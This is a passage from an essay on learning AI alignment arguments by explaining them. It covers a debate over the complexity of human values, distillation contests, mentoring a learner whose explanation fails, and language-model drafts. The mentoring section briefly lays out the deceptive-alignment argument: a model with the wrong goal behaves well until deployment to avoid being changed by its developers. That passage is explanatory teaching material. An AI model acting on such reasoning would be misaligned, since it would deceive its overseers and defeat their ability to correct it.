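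Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. He had never thought a superintelligent AI would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and an AI can predict people's wishes without sharing them. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but is impossible for other reasons.

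Barnett answered that he had been misread too. He had said explicitly that MIRI never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, and he thought Yudkowsky was responding to a "stock character" who stood for earlier critics.

Someone else made more progress by writing a short caricature of each side. Yudkowsky's was that human values are so complex that an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's was that a very short program can now ask GPT what is good, so the target is no longer complex. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate, and people started to argue about AI instead of about who had said what. One participant pointed out that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve any part of alignment. Another replied that the person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack context,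 while a language model built into the AI could share the AI's picture of the world.

An author may approve a summary and still dislike its emphasis. Barnett endorsed another summary, by a reader, Linch, at the top of his post. He later said it was reasonably accurate, but that he hadn't meant the simplicity of human values to be a large part of his argument.

A year after publication, Barnett hadn't changed his mind, but he thought he had been careless with his language and wrong to reply in MIRI's terms. He restated his main idea without them, saying that many people around 2015 worried that an AI would follow a flawed goal too literally, but that language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer of the post blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress. Another thought that people in the field had changed their minds since the old essays and forgotten doing so.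 A third suggested that someone who had just read the essays might know their contents better than someone relying on memories from 2008.

An explainer who consults an argument's author needs to separate the author's current view from what he originally wrote. The author is the best judge of his current view, but the explainer can check the original text herself. Neither establishes whether the argument is sound. Yudkowsky could be right about what he meant and still be wrong about AI. Barnett could be right that alignment is easier than people feared even if he misread the old essays.

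### What a contest and a course produced

In 2022, *Calling for Student Submissions* announced a contest for distillations of AI safety research, with a second prize of $1,250 and smaller prizes of $500 and $250. Judges would score entries on qualities including depth of understanding, clarity and originality.

The organiser later reported 48 entries from 26 universities. Five people who worked on alignment judged the entries, two to each. Both judges scored 19 of the entries above their own averages, but they disagreed about others. The winner, Adam Khoja, had distilled some of Wentworth's research. The organiser asked Wentworth for feedback and reported that Khoja seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a research training programme. The organiser took this as a sign that the contest could identify promising people to some degree.

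One winner is very little evidence for that, especially without a comparison with people who didn't win. The judges also scored finished texts, whose writers could have consulted the source throughout. Judges can spot a false statement, but they can't tell whether the writer could have given a second example. The contest did bring new people into the field, which was part of its purpose. Most of the entrants from Berkeley, the organiser's university, had not been involved with the local group before.

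*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a plan for something closer to a test. Groups of three or four people would work with a facilitator for six weeks. They would spend the first two weeks deciding what makes a distillation useful and how to write one, then apply their ideas to a piece of research, discuss their drafts, and review whether the ideas had been right. One applicant found the beginning too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it, which would have exposed gaps in understanding earlier. The announcement proposes a trial with three to five groups, so it doesn't report what participants learned.

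A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* thought some results from the whole wave of projects were great but many seemed "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Good distillation takes a lot of skill, which most people writing distillations to learn the material didn't have yet. The reviewer also noted that Wentworth had asked for distillers, not distillations, and that contests and training programmes don't automatically produce people who specialise in the work.

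This is one reader's impression, not based on a count of good and bad posts. One would also expect it if many of the posts were exercises. Learners could avoid the problem by showing early attempts only to a mentor or study group.

### What a mentor can do with a failed explanation

When a learner's explanation breaks down, it is better for the mentor to find out what kind of breakdown it was before supplying the missing step. If the mentor supplies it first, the learner will probably repeat the mentor's sentence next time, and neither will know whether she understands it.

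Suppose she says that a model with the wrong goal will behave well until deployment, but can't say why. The mentor can give her one premise, that the model expects developers to change it if it misbehaves, and ask her to continue. If she can finish the argument, she was missing only that premise. If she can't, the mentor might ask what the model would do if it expected developers to keep changing it forever. Someone who understands the argument will see that this model has nothing to wait for, while someone who has memorised the word "deployment" may answer that it would still misbehave on the day of release.

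Some learners will get the case right but still be unable to state the rule. They mainly need help with wording, and the word ban or a new example may be enough. If the mentor can't supply the missing reason either, the source may not contain it. The learner and mentor should then write the question down and look for an answer in other work or ask the author, because the argument itself may have a gap.

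If the explanation is written, the mentor can sit beside a newcomer and ask him to think aloud as he reads. Someone discussing Wentworth's post suggested testing distillations this way. The mentor will notice where the newcomer rereads a sentence or wrongly guesses what comes next, which the newcomer might never mention in a polite comment afterwards.

Whatever the cause, the learner should try to fix her explanation herself before she reads the answer, and explain the argument again a week or so later with a different example. Otherwise the mentor will be testing her memory of the correction.

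### When a language model writes the draft

A language model can write a clear explanation of mesa-optimization in seconds. The explanation may be useful to a reader, but it is nearly worthless as a test of the person who requested it, because the model will supply a plausible sentence exactly where she would have got stuck. Suppose such explanations convince 95% of listeners whether or not she understands the argument. If we thought there was a 60% chance that she understood it, we should still think so after a listener is convinced.

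If a model does the rewriting, the learner also misses the decisions that rewriting requires. In the word-ban example, she had to choose between a ranking inside the network and a pattern in its behaviour. A model will pick one, and she may not notice that there was a choice. Editing the model's draft doesn't fully replace writing her own, because she is judging sentences that already sound finished. The students who read out a script were in a similar position.

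The draft may not even show that the model can use the idea, because the models in the 2025 potemkin experiment often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. Newer models may fail less often, but a more capable model also makes the exercise easier to fake. It can produce a new example, avoid banned words, list the premises and predict what a well-known author would say. Anyone using the written versions in the table to assess someone else therefore has to watch that person write or question them afterwards.

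A learner who is testing only herself can keep most of the benefit by explaining the argument before she uses a language model. Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum recorded one of their conversations, gave the transcript to a language model, and then substantially revised the structure, substance and framing of the output. They had already had some version of the conversation several times, so the transcript contained their own explanations. A learner could do the same with a recording of her closed-book attempt, as long as she keeps the original, because the polished version will probably leave out the pause where she couldn't think of the next reason.
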